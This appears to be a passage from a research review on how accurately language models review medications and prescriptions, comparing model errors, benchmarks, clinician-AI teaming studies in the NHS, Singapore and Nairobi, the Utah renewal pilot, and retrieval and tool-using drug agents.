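| Protocol versus practice | Misunderstood how UK prescribing works | 30 |
| Factual error | Used a false fact about a drug or guideline | 25 |
| Process blindness | Chose a sensible goal but an unsafe way to reach it | 23 |

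#### Overconfidence

In 42 of the 51 cases, the model recommended a change before anyone had gathered the necessary information. One patient took methotrexate, which suppresses the immune system, for a rheumatological disease, and naproxen, an NSAID. The model flagged the interaction between the two drugs and recommended withholding the methotrexate. That could have caused a serious disease to relapse, and the clinician thought the specialist in charge of the treatment should decide.

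In the other nine cases, the model overlooked a danger. It sometimes missed that a patient on methotrexate was not taking folic acid, which reduces the drug's side effects. It often missed a high combined load of anticholinergic drugs, which can cause confusion and constipation.

#### Protocol versus patient

An 80-year-old woman had coronary heart disease, heart failure, chronic kidney disease and frailty. Nine months earlier, she had stopped taking aspirin, a statin, an ACE inhibitor and a beta-blocker. The model treated these as missing treatments and recommended restarting all four. That might have been right for a fitter patient, but the clinician considered stopping the drugs appropriate end-of-life planning.

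Another patient had atrial fibrillation, heart failure and low blood pressure, and took nebivolol, amlodipine, furosemide and spironolactone. The model was right that the patient needed less blood pressure treatment, but it recommended stopping nebivolol, a beta-blocker that was also controlling the patient's heart rate. Stopping it could have led to a fast rhythm and a hospital stay. The clinician would have stopped amlodipine instead.

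The model also applied some safety rules to patients they did not fit, the same weakness that MedPIC-Bench measures with its deactivation questions. A 68-year-old man with a creatinine of 135 micromoles per litre took 5 mg of apixaban twice a day. The model advised a lower dose because of his kidneys, but under the guideline a patient must also be over 80 or weigh less than 60 kg to need one. In another case, the model warned that taking low-dose atorvastatin with amlodipine could cause muscle damage. The clinician said this interaction matters only with simvastatin or a high dose of atorvastatin.

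#### Protocol versus practice

A 56-year-old woman had prescriptions for two strengths of ramipril, 2.5 mg and 1.25 mg, because her intended dose was 3.75 mg and no single tablet contains that amount. The model called this a duplicate and recommended stopping the smaller tablet.

The model also assumed that patients weren't taking medicines missing from their GP record. A 39-year-old woman with type 1 diabetes had no insulin prescription in her record, and the model recommended starting insulin urgently. People with type 1 diabetes can't survive long without insulin, so she must have been getting it elsewhere, probably from a hospital clinic.

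#### Factual errors

Monomil XL is a brand of isosorbide mononitrate, a drug for angina. The model wrongly took it to contain clopidogrel in one case, to be a calcium channel blocker in another and to be an opioid in a third. The study found five such errors, in which the model made up what a medicine contains.

Errors about guideline limits were more common, with 11 cases. For example, the model flagged 30 mg of citalopram a day as too much for a 49-year-old man because it applied a limit of 20 mg, when the limit for his age was 40 mg.

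Other errors involved how the body absorbs a drug. An 82-year-old woman with an eGFR of 50 took furosemide and candesartan and used ibuprofen gel for muscle pain. The model recommended stopping the gel immediately because of the risk of acute kidney injury. Ibuprofen tablets would have been a concern with those drugs, but very little ibuprofen reaches the blood from the gel.

#### Process blindness

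A 76-year-old woman with cognitive impairment and constipation took 10 mg of amitriptyline every night. Amitriptyline is strongly anticholinergic and can worsen both conditions, so the model was right to recommend stopping it. But it recommended stopping immediately, whereas the clinician wanted to reduce the dose over several weeks. The model made the same mistake with a woman who took two antidepressants, sertraline and duloxetine. It correctly identified the risk of serotonin syndrome, a dangerous excess of serotonin, but recommended stopping duloxetine immediately.

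One patient with type 2 diabetes had reduced kidney function (an eGFR of 30) and poorly controlled blood sugar. The model recommended stopping metformin without suggesting a replacement, which would have made the patient's blood sugar even worse.

### How much harm could the errors do?

An experienced clinician rated the harm that would probably result if someone followed the model's advice without checking it. The clinician expected no harm in 48.3% of cases, mild harm in 43.5%, and moderate harm, where the patient would need more treatment or suffer permanent harm, in 7.5%. One case could have led to severe harm, and none was likely to cause death.

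The paper describes these as shares of the 178 failures, but the percentages fit only a total of 147, the number of patients whose reviews were not fully correct. If 147 is the right total, 12 of the 277 reviews (4.3%) could have caused at least moderate harm.

The severe case involved a 76-year-old woman with heart failure and atrial fibrillation who took verapamil. Verapamil is contraindicated in heart failure, and the model recommended stopping it immediately. The recommendation did not account for the drug's role in controlling her heart rate, which could have risen dangerously without a replacement.

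Normand and colleagues caution that medication reviews mostly concern long-term drugs, where a mistake is less likely to be catastrophic than in an emergency. The low rate of severe harm may therefore be due more to the task than to the model.

### Patients on more medicines

To compare patients, the researchers combined the clinician's marks into a score from 0 to 1:

score = ½ × (F1 for the issues + mark for the intervention)

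The intervention earned 1 if correct, 0.5 if partly correct and 0 if wrong. If the model lists five issues, three of them correct, and misses none, its precision is 0.6 and its recall is 1, so its F1 is 0.75. If its intervention is partly correct, its score is about 0.63.

The average score was 0.83 for patients on up to four medicines and 0.65 for those on 15 or more. Scores also fell with age and with the number of long-term diseases. All three correlations were weak (−0.25 to −0.28), and together the factors explained only 10% of the variation in scores. Older patients tend to have more diseases and take more medicines, so the study could not separate the effects.

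Part of the decline may come from the scoring. The model gets a full score for a patient with no problems if it reports none, but for a patient with several problems it must get each one right. If patients on few medicines are more likely to have no problems, their average score will be higher even if the model reviews everyone equally well. The paper does not report the decline separately for patients who had a problem.

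### Ten runs and six configurations

The clinician could not grade thousands of outputs, so the researchers automated the grading. They had gpt-oss-120b turn the clinician's comments into an answer key and had another model compare new outputs with that key. They then ran each configuration ten times on the same patients.

The same record often produced very different reviews. On average, the best and worst of a patient's ten scores differed by 0.55 on the 0-to-1 scale, and only 27 of 190 patients had consistent scores. The automated grader caused little of this variation, because its marks barely changed when it regraded the same output. Hambrick and colleagues found similar instability in antibiotic doses.

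| Model | Reasoning effort | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | Medium | 0.459 |
| gpt-oss-120b | High | 0.435 |
| gpt-oss-120b | Low | 0.426 |
| gpt-oss-20b | Medium | 0.334 |
| MedGemma-27B | Not set | 0.239 |
| Gemma-3-27B | Not set | 0.196 |

More reasoning did not clearly help. At high reasoning effort, gpt-oss-120b found more of the issues in the answer key than at medium effort (61.6% compared with 57.3%), but fewer of the issues it reported were correct (61.6% compared with 68.9%). The difference in overall score is about as large as the uncertainty in the averages. Medical training helped Gemma somewhat, but MedGemma still scored well below the smaller gpt-oss-20b.

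The answer key favours gpt-oss-120b because it consists of the clinician's comments on that model's output. Another model would lose points for finding a real problem that neither gpt-oss-120b nor the clinician had mentioned.

The researchers also added a line to each record giving the patient's ethnicity as White, Asian or Black. The average scores were nearly identical, at 0.471 to 0.474.

### Do errors of context outnumber errors of fact six to one?

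The paper classifies four of its five types of failure, 153 failures in total, as errors of contextual reasoning, and the other 25 failures as factual errors. Because contextual errors outnumber factual ones by about six to one, the researchers argue that giving models more medical knowledge, by retrieval or by training, would not fix most failures. The ratio depends on how they separated the two groups and on how they ran the study.

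#### Missing knowledge or poor reasoning?

Some of the "contextual" failures look like missing knowledge. The paper itself attributes the 30 misunderstandings of UK practice to "a gap in base knowledge". A model that knew which tablet strengths exist might not have called the ramipril prescriptions duplicates. The apixaban error also involved a guideline that the model either did not fully know or did not fully apply, and its output alone may not show which.

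#### The prompt

The researchers told the model to be decisive so that it would not answer every case with advice to see a doctor. They acknowledge that this may have contributed to its overconfidence, and the full prompt suggests that the effect could be large. The prompt did not allow a specialist referral as an intervention unless the model also stated what needed to happen. It also included a sample correct answer that began "Stop verapamil immediately" and a sample wrong answer that suggested a lower dose and close monitoring. In the case rated as potentially severe, the model gave almost exactly the advice in the sample correct answer to a patient for whom it was dangerous.

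In 54 failures, the model should have gathered information first. These are the 42 premature actions counted as overconfidence and another 12 counted as process blindness. The table shows how the ratio changes if those failures are left out, if the misunderstandings of UK practice count as missing knowledge, or both:

| Way of counting | Contextual | Factual | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| As published | 153 | 25 | 6.1 to 1 |
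| Without the 54 failures to gather information | 99 | 25 | 4.0 to 1 |
| UK practice counted as missing knowledge | 123 | 55 | 2.2 to 1 |
| Both changes | 69 | 55 | 1.3 to 1 |

The last row is an extreme case, because the prompt cannot have caused all 54 failures. Contextual errors are the larger group in every row, but six to one is the highest of the four ratios. The paper compares its result with a study by Kim and colleagues, in which 64% to 72% of medical hallucinations came from faulty reasoning, or only about two to one.

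The researchers had also told the model in the prompt that doctors often combine two prescriptions to reach a dose, and that it should consider whether a patient was near the end of life. It still objected to the two ramipril tablets and recommended four drugs for the frail woman of 80. Because the model had been given the relevant advice, a lack of general knowledge is a poor explanation for these errors, which strengthens the case that they were contextual.

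#### A clinician who saw the answer first

The clinician read the model's output before deciding what was wrong with the patient's medicines. Seeing an answer first can cause anchoring, a pull towards that answer. Experience reduces this effect but does not remove it. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026) describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. Wrong suggestions lowered the share of scans that very experienced radiologists rated correctly from 82.3% to 45.5%. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had been trained to use AI. Errors planted in ChatGPT's advice also lowered their diagnostic scores, by 14 percentage points.

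The order matters less in some settings. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues found no significant difference in overall diagnostic scores between clinicians who saw an AI's opinion before forming their own (85%) and those who saw it afterwards (82%). But the AI in that trial was usually right, so following it did little damage, whereas the NHS clinician had to notice when the model was wrong.

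Normand and colleagues tried to measure the anchoring. When they ran the model again, it flagged 96.4% of the patients it had flagged the first time, but left alone only 62.9% of those it had left alone before. They applied these rates to the clinician's 206 patients with a problem and 71 without:

(206 × 0.964 + 71 × 0.629) / 277 ≈ 87.8%

They treat this as the highest accuracy the model could reach. The clinician had agreed with the model in 95.7% of cases, so they conclude that anchoring raised agreement by at least 7.9 percentage points.

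That conclusion does not follow, because a model's agreement with itself is not a ceiling on its accuracy. If every run were right for 93.5% of patients, with independent errors, two runs would both be right or both be wrong for only

0.935² + 0.065² ≈ 87.8%

The anchoring effect could therefore be as small as about two points. It could also be much larger than 7.9 points, because a model can make the same mistake in every run and a clinician can accept it.

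There is a more direct reason to doubt the reported sensitivity of 100%. The clinician found no problem in any of the 59 patients the model had not flagged, but in later runs the model flagged such patients 37.1% of the time. Either those flags were false alarms, or the clinician missed problems that the first output had not mentioned. The sensitivity figure is correct only if all of those flags were false alarms.

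Anchoring could have made clinicians miss both kinds of error. They might have accepted a false but plausible dose limit, which is a factual error, or failed to notice that a recommendation did not suit the patient. We therefore don't know how anchoring affected the six-to-one ratio.

#### One grader

Experts often disagree about medication problems. In *Precision of Medication Therapy Problem Identification and Classification* (2021), 19 pharmacists reviewed the same cases, and their agreement on specific problems was only fair (an intraclass correlation of 0.30, where 1 is perfect). In *Pharmacist-led medication reviews for geriatric residents in German long-term care facilities* (2019), pharmacists documented only 36% of the problems on the experts' list, though the experts judged very few of the pharmacists' findings incorrect. In the NHS study, the clinician disagreed with the safety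 indicators in 22 of 73 cases.

At least one of the listed failures may be the grading clinician's mistake. The model recommended a statin for a woman with ischaemic heart disease. The clinician counted this as a factual error because her ten-year risk score was 7.8%, below the 10% threshold for treatment. But that score is meant for people who do not yet have heart disease. Doctors normally offer a statin to those who already have it, whatever their score.

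When a specialist rechecked a model's apparent errors on questions about cancer records, more than two in five were not clear errors. *Agentic clinical reasoning over longitudinal myeloma records* (Moll, Lübberstedt and colleagues, 2026) tested the same gpt-oss-120b model on questions about patients with multiple myeloma, a cancer of the bone marrow. Two oncologists answered each question without seeing the model's output, and a senior haematologist settled their disagreements. The model's answers differed from the agreed ones in 115 of 469 cases. The haematologist reviewed those 115 and found that in 39 the model's answer was acceptable or the question was ambiguous, and in 11 the model was right and the oncologists were wrong.

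#### Records without notes

The missing notes probably increased the number of contextual errors. A note about the 80-year-old woman's goals of care might have kept the model from recommending the drugs she had stopped. The clinician had no such note either and had to infer why she had stopped them, so nobody in the study could be certain the model was wrong about her.

More text would not have prevented every error. A few records included short comments on prescriptions, but the model did not always use them. One 95-year-old man had two ACE inhibitors on his list, with a comment that he should take ramipril only until quinapril was back in stock, but the model still warned that he was taking both. In the myeloma study, where the model could search complete reports and notes, Moll and colleagues found clinically significant errors in 7.0% of its answers. On the hardest questions, which required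 combining several documents, it agreed with the experts only 65.1% of the time.

#### Other models

The researchers sorted failures by type only for gpt-oss-120b and compared models only by overall score, although the paper's abstract presents the five failure patterns as common to all the models tested. All six configurations were open-weight models small enough to run on two graphics processors, because the records could not leave the secure system. Stronger models might make fewer errors of either kind, and the ratio between the two could rise or fall.

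Newer models also make reasoning errors in other tasks, such as MedPIC-Bench's deactivation questions. *Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning* (2026) examined the written reasoning of 17 models as they worked through diagnostic cases. The models rarely invented information. Their most common errors were ending the search too early, settling on a diagnosis too soon and anchoring on an early idea. The share of evaluations with an error varied widely by model, from 1.7% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 26.7% for Qwen3 Next 80B. The study checked for invented facts about patients but not for mistaken drug knowledge, such as the errors about Monomil XL, so it can't confirm the six-to-one ratio for prescribing.

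## How do models compare with clinicians, alone and together?

On written tests of drug knowledge and prescription review, the best models of 2025 scored at least as well as pharmacists and family doctors. Clinicians who worked with a model usually did better than clinicians without one. But they often did not use its good advice, and in one study pharmacists found fewer dosing errors with a model's help than without it.

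A model that gets half of its prescriptions exactly right could be better or worse than doctors, but few of the tests described so far put the same questions to clinicians. One exception was the study of surgical inpatients, in which Katana AI's interaction alerts were correct somewhat more often than the pharmacists'.

### Pharmacists and models on one exam

*Human-Level and Beyond* (Yang, Bian and colleagues, 2025) introduces RxBench, a Chinese benchmark of prescription review. Its 2,259 questions come from textbooks for clinical pharmacists and cover 14 types of prescription error. These include familiar errors, such as a wrong dose, a contraindicated drug or two drugs that do the same thing, as well as errors that rarely appear in such tests, such as the wrong fluid for diluting an injection or a missing record of an allergy test.

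The researchers tested 18 models from late 2024 and the first half of 2025, then compared them with 27 pharmacists from three hospitals on 100 of the questions. The pharmacists had no reference books and two hours to finish, an average of 72 seconds per question. Principal pharmacists were the most senior of the three ranks that took part.

| Type of question | Best model | Principal pharmacists | Pharmacists |
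|---|---|---|---|
| One right answer (51 questions) | 94.1% (Grok-4) | 90.2% | 83.3% |
| Several right answers, whole set required (10 questions) | 80.0% (Qwen3-235B) | 23.3% | 22.4% |
| Written review, partial credit (39 questions) | 43.1% (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 32.2% | 24.5% |

Grok-4's lead over the principal pharmacists in the first row was two questions out of 51. Pharmacists of every rank did far better there than the weakest model, Baichuan2-13B, which scored 58.8%. The largest gap, in the second row, comes from only ten questions. On those, the pharmacists chose most of the right options but seldom the full set for a question. Their F1 was 0.74 to 0.77, against more than 0.94 for the best models.

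The written questions are the closest to real work, because the reviewer reads a patient's details and a prescription, names the type of error and proposes a correction. Neither pharmacists nor models did well on them. Principal pharmacists scored below Gemini 2.5 Pro but above GPT-4o, which got 23.0%.

The scoring was also harsh, because an answer that named the wrong type of error got no marks, and the types overlap. Too high a dose of a drug cleared by the kidneys, given to someone with poor kidney function, could count as an "inappropriate dosing regimen" or an "unsuitable patient population". A pharmacist who saw the danger but chose the wrong one of these labels could have scored zero.

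Yang and colleagues suggest that pharmacists did worse partly because they specialise, while the exam covered topics from pregnancy to psychiatry. Neither side could use reference books, which was a bigger change for the pharmacists, who normally look things up. The results show that the best models can recall more than a pharmacist can across many fields. They are weaker evidence of how the two would compare at reviewing prescriptions on a ward, where cases are less tidy than in a textbook.

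### Family doctors and AMIE

Google's research system AMIE (Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer) has one component that talks with the patient and another that searches clinical guidelines and writes a treatment plan. *Towards Conversational AI for Disease Management* (Palepu, Liévin and colleagues, 2025) compared it with 21 primary care doctors from Canada and India. Actors played 100 invented patients, each of whom had three text-chat visits with AMIE and three with a doctor. Many of the patients had several diseases that required trade-offs, or did not tell the whole truth. AMIE and the doctors could consult the same 627 guideline documents.

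Specialists who did not know who had written each plan judged 88% of AMIE's plans appropriate after the first visit, compared with 74% of the doctors'. The difference was no longer significant at the later visits. A precise treatment plan names the drug, dose, route and duration. AMIE's treatment plans were precise enough in 90% to 94% of cases, depending on the visit, and the doctors' in 67% to 70%.

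The format probably helped AMIE. In a clinic, doctors enter orders in software that often fills in standard doses, so they have less reason to type out every detail. The guidelines were also British, and none of the doctors practised in Britain.

Palepu and colleagues tested drug knowledge separately with RxQA, a set of 600 multiple-choice questions based on US drug labels and the British National Formulary. Pharmacists revised the questions and rated their difficulty. Three doctors in each country answered them from memory and then with the relevant drug label. AMIE also answered twice, the second time with access to the two drug references. Each question had four options, so guessing would score about 25%.

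| Questions | AMIE, from memory | Doctors, from memory | AMIE, with references | Doctors, with the label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easier (282) | 52.8% | 46.5% | 73.8% | 67.4% |
| Harder (318) | 50.6% | 41.5% | 57.9% | 47.8% |

AMIE's lead was statistically significant only on the harder questions. Looking things up raised both the doctors' and AMIE's scores by about 21 percentage points on the easier questions but only six or seven on the harder ones. Even with the right label available, the doctors answered fewer than half of the harder questions correctly.

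The researchers made the questions unusually difficult by keeping only those that Gemini 1.5 Flash, the model behind AMIE, could not answer without the label. This also lowered AMIE's scores when it answered from memory. No pharmacists took the test, although in many hospitals they would check such details.

### Harm from what a model leaves out

Clinicians divide harmful advice into two kinds. An error of commission is recommending something that could hurt the patient, such as a contraindicated drug. An error of omission is failing to recommend something the patient needs, such as a blood test after a dose change. Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2026) measured both in *First, do NOHARM*.

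They started from real messages in which primary care doctors at Stanford had asked a specialist for advice, and altered details to protect the patients. The benchmark has 100 of these cases across ten specialties. Each also has ten variants with changed details that do not affect the right advice, which makes 1,100 tasks. For the 100 cases, the researchers listed 4,249 things a doctor might do, such as ordering a test, starting a drug or arranging a follow-up visit. Three doctors rated each action on a scale from 1 to 9, for a total of 12,747 ratings:

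- 7 to 9 means that the doctor should do it, and leaving it out is an error of omission
- 4 to 6 means that the balance of benefit and harm is uncertain
- 1 to 3 means that the doctor should not do it, and recommending it is an error of commission

The ends of the scale mark the most serious errors. An error counted as severe only if all three raters agreed that it was.

The main results cover 20 language models and four clinical systems that search medical sources before they answer. Following a system's advice could have caused severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the system, compared with 37% for doing nothing. The four clinical systems had the lowest rates. Having one model review another's answer also helped, provided the final reviewer was a strong model.

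More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions, but these included tests, referrals and advice to the patient as well as drugs, so the figure does not measure how often a model left out a needed medicine. Wu and colleagues say that many omissions concerned counselling and follow-up. The automatic grader also often counted an action as missing when the answer implied it without stating it.

Dosing errors had less effect on the main score because an answer with the right drug but the wrong dose or duration earned half credit. A system could therefore score fairly well while making the kidney-dosing mistakes that matter most in these patients. The variants are more informative about patients with long histories, because some of them added a past illness that did not change the right advice. Every model did worse on the variants.

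One case shows an error of commission, where a model recommends a risky treatment. A woman of 68 with advanced melanoma had a severe reaction to an infusion of nivolumab, a cancer immunotherapy. GPT-5.5 advised holding the next dose, consulting her oncologist and referring her urgently to an allergist. Gemini 2.5 Pro advised giving her drugs to dampen the reaction and then a slower infusion, because she had no alternatives and wanted to continue. A doctor reading Gemini's plan would at least see the risky step written down.

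### Doctors with GPT-5.4

The same paper reports a randomised study of 101 US doctors in general fields, mostly internal, family and emergency medicine. Each doctor wrote plans for six of the cases in April 2026. They could use ordinary references but no AI for two cases, a chat window with GPT-5.4 for two, and anything they liked for the other two.

Doctors scored modestly higher when they had access to AI, but their plans still scored below those of leading models working alone. Some doctors never used the AI chat window they were given. Those who did averaged 1.8 rounds of messages per case, and doctors who sent more messages did not score higher.

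GPT-5.4 often suggested appropriate actions that the doctors then left out of their plans. The doctors also thought of appropriate actions that GPT-5.4 had missed. Wu and colleagues calculated that adding all of GPT-5.4's suggestions to the doctors' plans would have produced better scores than either achieved separately.

More complete answers score higher, which may make the doctors look worse than they are. A doctor may not write down advice that any colleague would take for granted, even when told to give a full plan. The comparison between doctors who used AI and those who did not is also weaker evidence than the randomised result, because the doctors chose whether to use it.

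### Pharmacists with a model's notes

The closest test of clinicians and models working together on medicines comes from Singapore. In *Large language model as clinical decision support system augments medication safety*, Ong, Jin and colleagues (2025) wrote 40 hospital cases from 16 specialties and planted 91 prescribing errors in them. The typical patient had 13 medication orders. Sixteen of the 40 patients had moderate to severe kidney disease, and 19 had diabetes with complications.

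Six pharmacists reviewed one set of seven or eight cases alone and another set with notes from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. To count as correct, an answer had to identify the drug and the problem, propose a suitable action and pose no significant risk to the patient. The pharmacists found 46% of the errors alone and 61% with the notes, while Claude alone found 51%. With so few pharmacists, the differences between these three results were not statistically significant (p = 0.38).

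Pharmacists with the notes found 66% of the errors that could cause serious harm, and Claude alone found 52%. The paper describes the joint result as 1.5 times that of pharmacists alone, which implies that pharmacists alone found about 44%.

The pharmacists did worse with the notes in one category, wrong doses, where their success rate fell from 52% to 43%. Ong and colleagues point out that dosing practice varies between regions and hospitals, and that Claude's general training may not have included the latest rules. The pharmacists had the hospital's own guidelines both with and without the notes. A confident note may have made them less likely to look up the dose, though the drop could also be chance.

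A simple calculation shows how much the pairing might have achieved. If the pharmacists and Claude missed errors independently, and the pharmacists accepted everything that Claude got right, together they would have found

1 − (1 − 0.46) × (1 − 0.51) ≈ 74%

The pharmacists found 61% of the errors. Some errors are probably hard for both the pharmacists and the model to catch, which would lower the maximum they could find together. The pharmacists may also have rejected correct notes from the model, as the doctors in the NOHARM study did with correct suggestions from GPT-5.4.

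*Real-world evaluation of large language models in detecting drug-related problems*, a 2026 study in haematology care, examines how far models and pharmacists agree. Agreement helps show whether a model could fit into a pharmacist's work, but it cannot reveal a problem that both missed.

### A safety net in Nairobi

In the Singapore study, pharmacists read the model's notes before giving their own answer. At Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Nairobi, clinicians write their notes and prescriptions first, and a tool called AI Consult, which ran on GPT-4o, checks them in the background. It shows a green tick if it finds no concerns, a yellow bell for moderate ones and a red pop-up for serious ones. The clinician has to acknowledge a red alert but can still ignore its advice.

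*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports a study of the tool across 39,849 visits to 15 clinics, although its two groups add up to 39,579. Half of the clinicians, chosen at random, could see the alerts. Independent doctors rated a sample of 5,666 visits without knowing which group each came from. OpenAI funded the study and took part in the analysis.

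Clinicians with the tool made 12.7% fewer treatment errors and were less likely to prescribe the wrong medicine. The paper also reports one treatment error avoided for every 13.9 visits. Together, these figures imply that the share of visits with a treatment error fell from about 57% to about 50%. The exact rates are uncertain, because two doctors who rated the same visit agreed only modestly on whether it contained an error (a kappa of 0.22).

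The tool had little effect until managers pushed clinicians to use it. In the first month, treatment errors fell by only 4.3%, which could have been due to chance. Managers then coached clinicians individually and showed them how often they left red alerts unresolved. The share of visits that ended with an unresolved red alert dropped from 35–40% to 20%.

A later randomised trial in the same network, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), followed 9,691 patients for 14 days. Treatment failed in 2.2% of patients whose clinicians had the tool and 2.0% of the others. After adjustment for differences between clinicians and clinics, the odds of treatment failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the result was also compatible with no benefit (p = 0.13). The trial found no difference in correct antibiotic use among patients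 with fever, but treatment plans improved in the reviewed records.

The trial also examined how clinicians responded to 1,000 red alerts. Experts rated 92% of the advice as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, and 4% as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Clinicians followed the advice fully in only 19.5% of cases and partly in 57.3%. The experts judged the clinician's response unjustified in 71.6% of cases, which suggests that much of the advice's possible benefit was lost because of how clinicians responded.

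Neither study provides much evidence about patients with several diseases. The median age in the first was about 21, and the researchers excluded visits under Penda's programme for chronic high blood pressure. In the second, only 136 of 9,347 patients were over 55.

### Can a reviewer see what is missing?

Developers and regulators often rely on a clinician to check a model's advice before it reaches the patient. The clinician can check for errors of commission because they appear in the plan. If a plan gives the 79-year-old woman ciprofloxacin every 12 hours, a pharmacist can check that interval against her creatinine clearance of 26 and the US label, and change it to every 18 hours.

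Now suppose the plan has the right dose but omits extra INR tests, a potassium test and a check that her metformin still suits her kidney function. The pharmacist could check every line and find no errors. To find the omissions, the pharmacist would have to work out independently what the plan should contain, which is most of the work the model was supposed to save.

The studies give some reason to doubt that reviewers do this reliably. In the NHS medication reviews, the clinician read the model's output first and found no problem in any patient the model had not flagged. In Nairobi, where the model was the reviewer, independent doctors found a treatment error in 33.6% of the visits in which AI Consult's last rating of the treatment was green. That was about half the rate for visits left in red (68.1%), so the ratings were informative, but a green rating was far from proof of a sound prescription.

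However, people and models miss different things. The doctors in the NOHARM study added actions that GPT-5.4 had left out, and the Singapore pharmacists found more serious errors with Claude's notes than Claude found alone. A clinician's check therefore catches some omissions. A hospital would need to know how many harmful drug omissions get past a reviewer who starts from a model's finished plan, but none of these studies measured that.

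### AI renewals in Utah

Utah is testing how far that check can be relaxed. In January 2026 it began a programme, run by the company Doctronic, in which an AI system can legally take part in decisions to renew prescriptions for patients with chronic conditions. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026) calls it the first state-approved programme of its kind. The state agreed not to enforce its unprofessional-conduct laws against the developer, according to Stanford's *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026). By April, Utah also had an agreement with a second company, Legion Health (Drug Topics, 2026).

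The Doctronic pilot limits risk mainly by restricting what the system can prescribe. The system can renew a medicine for 30, 60 or 90 days only if a licensed provider has already prescribed it, according to TechTarget. It covers 190 routine medicines and excludes controlled substances, injectables, and drugs for pain and ADHD, according to techdatorom's *Utah becomes first state to pilot AI for prescription renewals* (2026).

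These rules keep the system away from many of the hardest decisions in earlier tests, such as choosing an antibiotic or writing a regimen for intensive care. But they exclude only certain drugs, and a patient with several diseases may take mostly routine ones that the system can still renew. Renewal can also be the wrong decision, even when it looks routine, because a drug that was safe when first prescribed may need to be reduced or stopped once the patient's kidneys weaken.

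Catching such a change requires recent facts about the patient. A pharmacist quoted in Drug Topics points out that the system cannot measure the blood pressure of someone who wants more of the ACE inhibitor lisinopril, but a pharmacist can. In May, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) considered whether the pilot should require access to the patient's existing health record. Without the record, the system may have to rely on the patient to report a new diagnosis or an abnormal kidney test.

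The state's medical licensing board also had concerns. Eleven of its 14 members signed a letter about the pilot in April, according to the reply from the state's licensing division and AI office (DOPL and OAIP, 2026).

In the first stage of oversight, doctors still review the system's work. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that in the first five months the system recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing doctors agreed with 91% of those recommendations. They disagreed with a recommended renewal in about one in 15 of all cases. The sample was small and the reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians. The state's AI office has begun an independent review.

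## What reduces the errors?

Each remedy tested so far addresses one kind of failure. A database supplies drug facts that a model lacks, and a program does arithmetic that a model gets wrong. Neither stops a model from applying a rule to a patient for whom the rule is wrong. The evidence comes mostly from written questions and benchmark cases. Only one of the studies below used hospital records, from 100 past stays, and none followed patients who received a model's advice.

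### Looking up drug facts

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a program searches a trusted source and adds the passages it finds to the model's prompt. In *Retrieval Augmented Large Language Model System for Comprehensive Drug Contraindications*, Bang, Yoon and colleagues (2025) connected GPT-4o mini to Korea's Drug Utilization Review database, which lists drugs to avoid in pregnancy, at certain ages or in combination. They tested it on 300 questions, such as whether a pregnant woman can take a named tablet. Half of the drugs or drug pairs in the questions were contraindicated.

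The abstract and the detailed results give different accuracies:

| Question about | GPT-4o mini alone | With the database (detailed results) | With the database (abstract) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pregnancy | 0.52 | 0.94 | 0.87 |
| A child's age | 0.50 | 0.92 | 0.94 |
| Two drugs together | 0.51 | 0.79 | 0.89 |

The paper's counts of right and wrong answers match the detailed results, so those are probably correct.

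Without the database, GPT-4o mini did no better than guessing. Its F1 of 0.67 to 0.68 is about what a model would get by answering "contraindicated" every time, with a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.5:

2 × 0.5 × 1 / (0.5 + 1) ≈ 0.67

The questions used Korean brand names, which may have made them especially hard for a model working from memory.

With the database, the system still missed 21 of the 50 contraindicated pairs. In all 21 cases, it found no evidence and answered that the pair was safe. The database lists only contraindications, so a failed search looks the same as a search for a safe pair. At a miss rate of 42%, the system would miss about two of the five dangerous pairs in the earlier example of a patient on ten drugs.

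The contraindicated pairs in the test came from the database, so an ordinary rule-based checker with the same data and the right drug names would have found all 50. For pairs of drugs, an exact lookup is safer than a search for similar text. The questions gave no patient details other than pregnancy or childhood, so the study could not show whether the model would apply a rule correctly to someone with several diseases.

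### TxAgent and its drug tools

An AI agent is a model that works in several steps and can call other programs, known as tools. TxAgent (Gao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) is a small Llama model with 8 billion parameters, trained to use 211 tools, many of which look up a specific part of a US drug label. TxAgent describes the kind of tool it needs, and a second model suggests matching ones. TxAgent then fills in the drug or disease, reads the result and decides whether to search again.

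In one example, a patient had high blood pressure and second-degree AV block, a fault in the heart's electrical signals. TxAgent first searched for blood pressure drugs and found ten. It then searched for labels that list AV block as a contraindication, ruled out two drugs, and gave the remaining eight as its answer. This procedure covers only the drugs that the first search returns, and it might miss a label that describes the heart problem in other words.

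The developers tested TxAgent on 456 multiple-choice questions about treatments for specific patients, such as a pregnant woman or someone taking an interacting drug. TxAgent got 86.8% right, compared with 74.1% for GPT-4o and 56.1% for the Llama model it was built from. When the models had to propose a treatment before seeing the options, TxAgent scored 75.0% and GPT-4o 61.4%.

This comparison favours TxAgent because GPT-4o had no tools, and the developers wrote the questions from the same US drug documents that TxAgent's tools search. The questions also concerned drugs approved in 2024, after the training data for TxAgent's base model ended. When another language model imitated the tools' output from memory, TxAgent's multiple-choice score fell to 67.1% or 74.8%, depending on which model was used. Much of its advantage therefore came from real drug data.

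Access to the tools was not enough, however. Two other Llama models, trained for general tool use, did far worse than TxAgent with the same tools. One scored only 18.2% on the multiple-choice questions. On a related test, each gave no valid answer more than half of the time, often because it repeated the same calls until it ran out of steps.

#### Newer models with a web search

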